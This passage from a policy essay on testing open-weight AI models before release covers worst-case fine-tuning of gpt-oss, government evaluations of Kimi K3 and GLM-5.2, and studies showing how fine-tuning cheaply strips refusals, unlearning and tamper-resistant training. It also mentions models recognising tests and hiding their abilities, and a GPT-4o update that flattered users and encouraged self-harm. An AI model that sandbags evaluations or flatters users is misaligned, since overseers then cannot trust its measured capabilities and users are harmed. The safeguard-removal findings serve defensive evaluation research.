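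In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It scored below the expert baseline of 54 per cent at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it for that task. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On these, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But when the team compared the released version without browsing, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

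The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly for general reasons: it misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

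According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after robust fine-tuning. OpenAI then published the weights.

The team did not modify the rival open-weight models, which makes them look weaker than they could be and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. This limitation therefore does not undermine the decision to release. But the team may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Its training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and it gave the model only simple tools. It also did not try large-scale training on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Such training might not have helped much, because OpenAI's o4-mini had seen about twice as much biology material and did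 no better on biology tests.

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and rated six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. The review led to improvements, including better training data on faulty protocols and extra checks on a biology test that had overstated models' performance.

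METR did not get a clear account of what would count as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not how close the model came to the thresholds. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for making the release decision without external oversight. METR's role was advisory, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

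### What newer models have changed

The reassuring cybersecurity result depended on weaknesses that newer open-weight models have partly overcome. The British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026, on a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company. The network also differs from those in OpenAI's study, so the scores are not directly comparable.

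*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by a separate evaluator, Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks, interpreted feedback from its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than the earlier GLM-5.2. OpenAI's extra training failed to give gpt-oss similar skills, but an attacker who modified Kimi K3 would start with a model that already has them.

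The comparison models have also changed. OpenAI could reasonably use o3 as a reference in 2025, but a model released in late 2026 could be far more capable than o3 and still add little to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach the High threshold without any one of them making a large jump, so they recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

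Larger models, however, are more expensive to modify. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times that of gpt-oss-120b. A budget that covered extensive retraining of gpt-oss-120b would pay for much less retraining of Kimi K3. Fewer groups can afford to modify the larger model, but any one of them could publish its modified version for everyone else to use.

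### Testing after publication

CAISI needs no permission to test published weights, and it has repeatedly evaluated Chinese models this way. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of the model's release, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the model trailed the leading American models by about eight months on the agency's overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

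CAISI describes its method most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of the scores Z.ai published. It then compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, whose outer safeguards it had switched off to measure their full capabilities.

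| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on flaws in browser software | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
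| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The models performed almost equally on science questions, but the open-weight ones were well behind on cyber and software tasks. A tester who tested only general knowledge would miss the difference that matters most for security. In June 2026, however, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

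GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (a working method of attacking a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI's evaluation was independent and detailed, but CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it measured only what an attacker could achieve through prompts. It did not test a worst case, such as a version with the refusals removed, although it had the weights and could have made one.

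Omitting that step probably made less difference to the cyber results, since the model rarely refused those tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. In biology, where refusals are more common, a version with its safeguards removed could have produced quite different results.

### Easy to repeat, hard to act on

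Openness makes these results easier to check across borders. A laboratory in Singapore or Beijing can download the same GLM-5.2 file that CAISI used, run the same public tests and see whether it gets the same scores. The developer of a closed model can change it behind the API and decides which foreign agencies may test it without safeguards. Independent checking is particularly useful when a government agency evaluates a rival country's products, because other countries don't have to rely on that agency's result. The necessary skills are widespread. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights.

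To check a test result, a second laboratory needs the settings and the questions as well as the model file. CAISI found that scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a special prompt from Z.AI. Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly below that of the older Opus 4.6. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train their models on it. This makes the result more trustworthy in one respect, but it also prevents Z.AI from checking it.

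These tests also come late. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, published the assessment on 17 July. By then, the model had been publicly available to download for a month.

The two institutes were faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot opened the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on the same test, so differences of two or three points mean little. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

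Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*, four days after these results arrived. Neither institute had the power to delay the release. The early test was also less thorough, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which evaluations the institutes could run, and the assessment reports no test of a modified version. An outside agency can usually run a full worst-case test before release only if the developer gives it the weights or agrees to modify the model for it.

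### Whether derivatives make a test obsolete

Opponents of testing open-weight models before release argue that the results would not stay valid for long. In *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli writes that users can create thousands of variants of a published model, so a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give users a "misleading government-approved glow". He would rather test high-risk systems where they operate, together with their tools, permissions and network access.

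Oktenli's criticism applies well to an ordinary test. Once people have modified the model, its refusal rate is weak evidence of how the versions in use behave. Testing every derivative is unrealistic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the obstacles, including the number of models, the variety of their designs and the computation needed to simulate attacks on each. Oktenli's own proposal would help with hospitals or banks that deploy open-weight models openly, but a criminal group would not submit its system for inspection.

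In a worst-case test, the tester looks for the most dangerous derivative that an adversary could make within a given budget. This avoids much of the difficulty because the tester does not have to predict which derivatives will appear. If the tester finds the most dangerous one, no other derivative made within that budget will be more dangerous, however many appear. Experience with gpt-oss gives this argument some support. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions with their refusals removed have appeared since the model's release. OpenAI had already tested that kind of modification, so the number of copies does not by itself make its findings obsolete.

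The difficulty is that the tester cannot know whether a more dangerous derivative is possible. For any one measure of dangerous capability, the scores should line up as follows:

released model ≤ tester's best modified version ≤ best version possible within the budget

An ordinary test measures the first quantity and a worst-case test measures the second, but the safety decision depends on the third. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks as giving "tighter upper bounds", which is true only if the tester is at least as skilled as every real attacker in the chosen tier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still do not know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because it proves that a dangerous version can be made, whereas a good result may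 only mean that the tester missed a better method.

New tools can make the estimate too low even if nobody changes the weights. OpenAI's team tried several ways to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points. But the team used basic tools, and it noted that other researchers had improved models' performance by having one agent keep track of an attack and delegate tasks to other agents. Someone could build such a system around gpt-oss years after its release.

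Better fine-tuning methods and cheaper computing have a similar effect, since an attacker with the same budget can do more. Well-meaning developers may also do some of the retraining an attacker would need. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start with that model and benefit from the start-up's investment. OpenAI had excluded this case from its study.

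Test results are also less certain when models recognise a test and hide their abilities. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that models get predictably better at telling tests from real use as they get larger. This could make the largest models the hardest to assess. Fine-tuning a model to perform as well as it can may reduce the problem, but testers cannot assume that it does. Testers who have the weights can at least look for signs of concealment in the model's internal activity.

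Oktenli's objection therefore shows that a test result needs a date and a stated adversary, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the methods used after initial training, the model's architecture, its tools and agent abilities, or how the developer releases it. These triggers work best for changes that the developer makes. After the model is published, testers should also retest in response to outside developments, such as a better fine-tuning method or a new agent system that raises the scores of similar models. The clearest trigger would be a public derivative that outscores the tester's best version, because it would prove the earlier estimate too low. A new result can warn defenders and inform the decision about the developer's next model.

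### How many developers publish such tests

Few developers of open-weight models publish evaluations designed for open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

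The 36 developers did not necessarily behave recklessly. Some may have run tests without publishing them, and a simulated attack may not be worth the expense for a small model far below the frontier. Tse and colleagues would themselves allow simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

The developers of some of the strongest models have published little about safety testing. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but published no comparable evaluations. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, it reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards, according to CAISI. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not disclosed which attackers they worry about. Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for when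 or how to release advanced models openly, so even a developer willing to publish a worst-case test must choose its own adversary, budget and pass mark.

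## Whether safeguards can survive release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer screen requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or correct every copy at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

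A developer can publish a content filter with the weights, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the filter. Tse and colleagues point out that labels marking text or images as AI-generated have the same weakness, because a service can attach them to everything it produces but a person running the model privately can leave them off.

After a model's release, only protections built into its weights work without the user's cooperation. Developers have tried to build in such protections by training a finished model to refuse harmful requests, by removing its hazardous knowledge or hardening it against retraining, and by keeping hazardous material out of the training data.

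### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker does not have to teach it anything dangerous. A short round of fine-tuning that rewards compliance is usually enough to remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken them by accident.

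In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) measured how far this weakness extends by subjecting 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its competence is not much use to a criminal. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74, including for five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially hardened.

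Refusals still stop people who use a model as its developer released it. But Transformer reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the guardrails deliberately removed.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning goes further than refusal training by trying to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that hazardous text produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. If it works, the model can no longer interpret text about the hazardous subject.

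Fine-tuning can quickly reverse much of the effect of unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove medical knowledge from a model as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At first the model was much worse at predicting medical text than models that had seen little medicine in training. When they fine-tuned it on medical papers, most of the difference disappeared almost immediately. Unlearning probably disrupts the model's access to what it knows without erasing it, and a little further training restores the access.

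Tamper-resistant training tries to anticipate this attack. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails. The best-known example is a method called TAR. A related method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material towards random noise, so that an attacker's training has less to build on. Both seemed to hold up well in their inventors' tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, recount how Qi and colleagues later overturned those conclusions by changing incidental details of the attack, such as the random seed, the training software or the data. Hossain and colleagues describe a wider pattern: inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred.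 (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker only trains for longer and changes nothing else. They surveyed fifteen defences. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it lose its general abilities if someone tries to teach it that behaviour. They built six of the defences into four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times, at three different learning rates.

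Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. One defence still kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. But the researchers deliberately used a plain attack, and a real attacker could adapt it to the defence.

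The underlying difficulty is that the developer has to commit to a defence before release, based on some assumption about how the attacker will train the model. The attacker then studies the published weights and picks a method and a budget that go beyond that assumption. Hardening a finished model can still delay attackers and deter those who give up easily, but the experiments so far give no reason to expect it to stop a persistent one.

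### Keeping hazardous material out of training

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data before pretraining. This is meant to keep the model from learning the material, which avoids the problem of removing the knowledge later. An attacker who wants the missing capability then has to train the model on the subject, which takes more data and computing than restoring a capability it had already learned.

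O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To build a filter for the training data, they used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Any document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The strictest version of the filter deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main training set. A gentler version passed suspect documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

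The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original set, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

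The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as with the best safeguards applied to a finished model. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

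Ten thousand steps is a large number by the standards of earlier research but a small obstacle in practice because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, someone who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as roughly the point at which the lost performance returns, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. Either way, the computing cost, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues put at about $50 for one such attack, is too low to deter anyone.

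O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle most with finding good training data. The harmless stand-in data and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and collecting dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Their expectation is plausible for a lone novice but less so for a state laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the effort of assembling such data relates to how well the attack works.

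### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular scientific paper, but not without it. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A user could supply the missing facts in the same way by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

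The team found that circuit breaking helped here because it prevented the model from using hazardous text, even when that text contained the answer. The two methods together defended against more attacks than either did alone. But no model, even with both protections, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little, because if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly. This argument is fair when one abstract answers the question, but weaker when a task requires combining dozens of papers and troubleshooting a procedure, where a capable model would help a novice most. Their test did not cover such tasks.

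### What the 2026 studies add

Researchers have since tested filtering across a range of model sizes, all smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. They agree that filtering suppresses a subject more strongly in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else.

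Rathi and Radford found the same with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and also showed that the filter's design matters a great deal. When they deleted individual medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

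The level of filtering also affected how easily an attacker could undo it. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after word-level filtering as after unlearning. After document-level filtering, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one study measured recovery by how well the model predicts medical text and the other by how well it answers questions. Still, it is hard to judge how durable a safeguard is when a developer says only that it "filtered the data."

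Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second measure. At regular intervals during pretraining, they deliberately made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the model's medical ability as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But the attacker still needed only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used in pretraining, compared with 0.1 million for filtering alone. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

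Results for specialised biological models are more discouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and help scientists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But viral sequences are mostly public, so someone attacking these models would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

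Fine-tuning may not be necessary to recover capabilities that filtering was meant to remove. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal activity still contained enough information to predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering.

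These models are all far smaller than the ones that worry governments. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Technical Problems* says it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each example and might pick up a subject from the few documents that slip through. It also notes that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss turned out to be ineffective, and that developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell whether the method failed or was poorly carried out.

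### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found only in a small part of a model's training data. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons fits this description. It appears in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary, which is why a list of key terms could find it. A model that has never read about modifying viruses can still write letters, summarise contracts and explain how cells divide.

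Filtering training data does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text or comply with harmful requests. A model can pick these up from almost anywhere in its training data, and they don't depend on knowing any particular fact. Some researchers have found that filtering out toxic text made models easier to manipulate in certain ways, perhaps because a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it.

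Hacking falls between specialist knowledge and general tendencies. A filter can remove the specialist knowledge, such as published accounts of past attacks. But finding a flaw in a program mostly means reading code closely and working out how it might go wrong, as programmers do when they fix bugs. To remove that skill, a developer would have to cut much of the code from the training data. This would weaken the model's coding, which is one of the main things customers want, and deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. *Open Technical Problems* lists how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved question.

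The little evidence available suggests that filtering training data has a modest effect. When Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model lost less than ten points on the company's own security test and could still solve most of the problems. Roland and colleagues did suppress cybersecurity as a subject, but they removed research papers and kept ordinary code. They also measured only how well the model predicted the text of such papers, and a model can do that badly while still being good at breaking into computers.

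An attacker would probably also find it easier to restore a model's hacking skill than its biological skill. Only an expert or a laboratory can establish whether a biological procedure works, but a computer can automatically check whether an attack on a program has succeeded. This makes it easy to produce practice material for hacking in large quantities.

Even in biology, filtering removes some knowledge that vaccine researchers need. To avoid this, Roland and colleagues train a model with small add-on modules, each of which absorbs one hazardous subject. A developer can delete a module before handing the model over. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a service. The model with a module deleted resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one, but the team tested it against only about half a million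 tokens of fine-tuning. The team expects that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the deleted knowledge.

### What a testing agency could certify

On this evidence, an agency could not certify without qualification that any safeguard in published weights is durable. *Open Technical Problems* states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Like any worst-case result, a certificate would need to specify its date and the adversary it assumes, and the agency could certify only that the model's dangerous capability stayed below a given level under the attacks tested.

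The experiments suggest how to make such a certificate worth having. The agency should try each attack with many settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, because a defence can survive one and fail under another. It should keep training well past the point where the developer stopped. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it becomes more successful, a check taken from older research on attacks against AI systems. If it does, the shorter test overstated the model's resistance. The agency should also combine fine-tuning with a search tool or supplied documents, since that combination defeated every model in *Deep Ignorance*.

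O'Brien and colleagues used harmless substitutes for hazardous training data. A government agency with suitable security would be better placed than academic researchers to assemble the kind of data a real attacker would want, and it could record how much expert time this took. That would begin to show how hard the data is for an attacker to assemble, and the case for filtering depends most on this.

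The academics could tell when an attack had fully succeeded because they had trained an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison. The agency would lack such a model, because no developer is likely to pay for a second frontier model just to provide a reference. It would instead have to judge the modified model against a fixed capability threshold. This is closer to what the public needs to know, but it requires the agency to decide in advance how much capability is too much.

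The answer also depends on the adversary. Testers could certify refusal training only against people who will not alter the model or look for an altered copy. They might be able to certify careful filtering of a large language model's biology data against a competent programmer who has a server but no specialist data or scientific help. No published experiment would support certifying that safeguards can withstand a professional team with its own biologists, or that they can keep a model's hacking skill from anyone. Even a certificate that covers only weaker adversaries loses its value once a stronger one publishes a version of the model with the missing knowledge restored.

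Nobody can say in advance how long a certificate would remain valid. A safeguard's resistance can only decline as fine-tuning methods improve and useful data accumulates, so an agency would need to set an expiry date, retest the model, and withdraw the certificate if the model fails. An agency that relies on a safeguard to justify a release should ask how much harm would follow if the safeguard failed a year or two later, and whether defences would be ready by then.

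Filtering also has to be right the first time. A developer can repeat refusal training in days if a test goes badly, but may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long pretraining run, and fixing it can mean training the model again from scratch. Few companies would willingly do that with a model ready to release. An agency would have more influence if it examined the filter before pretraining began, by checking samples of what the filter removes and keeps, and by testing small models trained on the filtered data.

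## Deciding when weights may be published

A test result can change what happens to an open-weight model only until its weights are published. Anyone who wants the test to have an effect therefore has to decide in advance which result would stop publication and who would have to act on it.

The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the federal government to start by setting criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. It made this recommendation while CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The United States still has no binding criteria of this kind, so the decision rests with the developer.

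### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that developers can use to decide when to publish a model's weights. It covers only models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the best available. Its "red lines" and "yellow lines" come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as a model enabling a serious biological attack, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions.

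Developers consider four dimensions when adjusting these lines for public weights. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless operators. Enabling capability is what the model can do, including what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies that make DNA to order check what customers order.

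The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four dimensions together, but they give no formula for combining them. They accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model.

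Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. By this criterion, a model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. That makes sense for a product sold country by country, but weights posted on Hugging Face are available everywhere at once. A developer would have to consider the least prepared places where someone could use the model to do harm, and few developers know much about them.

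The judgement places the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (staged or restricted access) or a red zone (suspension). In the yellow zone, the developer may also offer the model through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, hosting platforms and defenders have to respond.

### A lower threshold for open models

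Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be set at a lower measured capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. A provider's controls can make a somewhat dangerous ability tolerable in a closed model, but publishing the weights removes those controls and gives every kind of attacker the model at the same time.

Z.AI's models show why the measured score needs a margin. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.AI published with the weights, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of software attacks, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with similar skill, computing power and training tasks might have made similar gains. Few groups have those resources, but a threshold based only on GLM-5.2's score would not have allowed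 for this possibility.

The rule can be written as:

threshold for open weights = threshold for a closed model − safety margin

Suppose a closed model may score up to 60 on a test of dangerous capability, and that modification could add 15 points. An open-weight model would then have to score below 45. But if the testers have already run a worst-case test, the score already includes most of those 15 points, and subtracting them would count the same danger twice. The limit would still need some margin for methods the testers missed and for the lack of monitoring after release. Tse and colleagues do not say how large that margin should be.

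The argument is weaker where a closed model's controls work badly, or where open weights help defenders more than attackers. July's industry letter on open weights (copy published by Microsoft, 2026) argues that they do, though it grants that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Tse and colleagues allow that the wider community's help in identifying threats might justify raising the threshold over time. That would be a reason to raise it once the help has had a measurable effect.

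As co-author, Z.AI helped write rules for its own products. The rules aren't obviously lenient, since they include the lower threshold and the suspension of dangerous releases. But the developer decides which zone its model belongs in, and scrutiny depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

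Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so the strictest level would seldom apply to a company like Z.AI. The choice of test also matters. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws (84.5 to 83.6 per cent), but was far behind on ExploitBench (54.4 to 76.5). The sliding scale also conflicts with the argument for a lower threshold, because an open-weight model does not become less dangerous when a closed competitor improves.

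### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

The sliding scale comes from the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds. ComplexDiscovery traces the idea's role in the policy debate to a December 2023 brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. Stopping a release that adds no danger would do researchers and businesses a great deal of harm while protecting almost nobody.

The answer depends on what counts as already available. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, which scored 32.2 and was the strongest open-weight model in Z.AI's comparison a month earlier. The release added a lot compared with Kimi K3 but seemed to add nothing compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a criminal who uses Sol has to get past OpenAI's safeguards and may lose the account, so the fairer baseline is what an attacker can actually obtain and use, which will usually be another open-weight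 model.

The comparison also includes the cost of running a model. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3, so more organisations can afford to run it. A model of that size that only matched Kimi K3's capability would still add some risk. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

Even with a good baseline, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that each release adds 5 per cent to the previous level of risk. (The figure is only an illustration, since nobody can measure risk this precisely.) After ten releases, the total is:

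1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63

Risk has risen by about 63 per cent, although no developer added more than 5 per cent. The next table applies two possible rules to this series. The moving rule allows any release that is at most 10 per cent riskier than the best model already available. The fixed rule allows any release with a risk of up to 150, where the starting level is 100.

| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Moving threshold | Fixed threshold |
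|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | Publish | Publish |
| 5 | 128 | Publish | Publish |
| 8 | 148 | Publish | Publish |
| 9 | 155 | Publish | Hold back |
| 10 | 163 | Publish | Hold back |

The moving threshold blocks no release in this series. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, because each publication raises the baseline for the next. The fixed threshold blocks the ninth release, but if a developer outside the rules publishes a model at 155 anyway, holding back an equivalent one achieves little and penalises the developer who complied. A fixed threshold therefore works best if developers in other countries observe it too, which would require an agreement between states.

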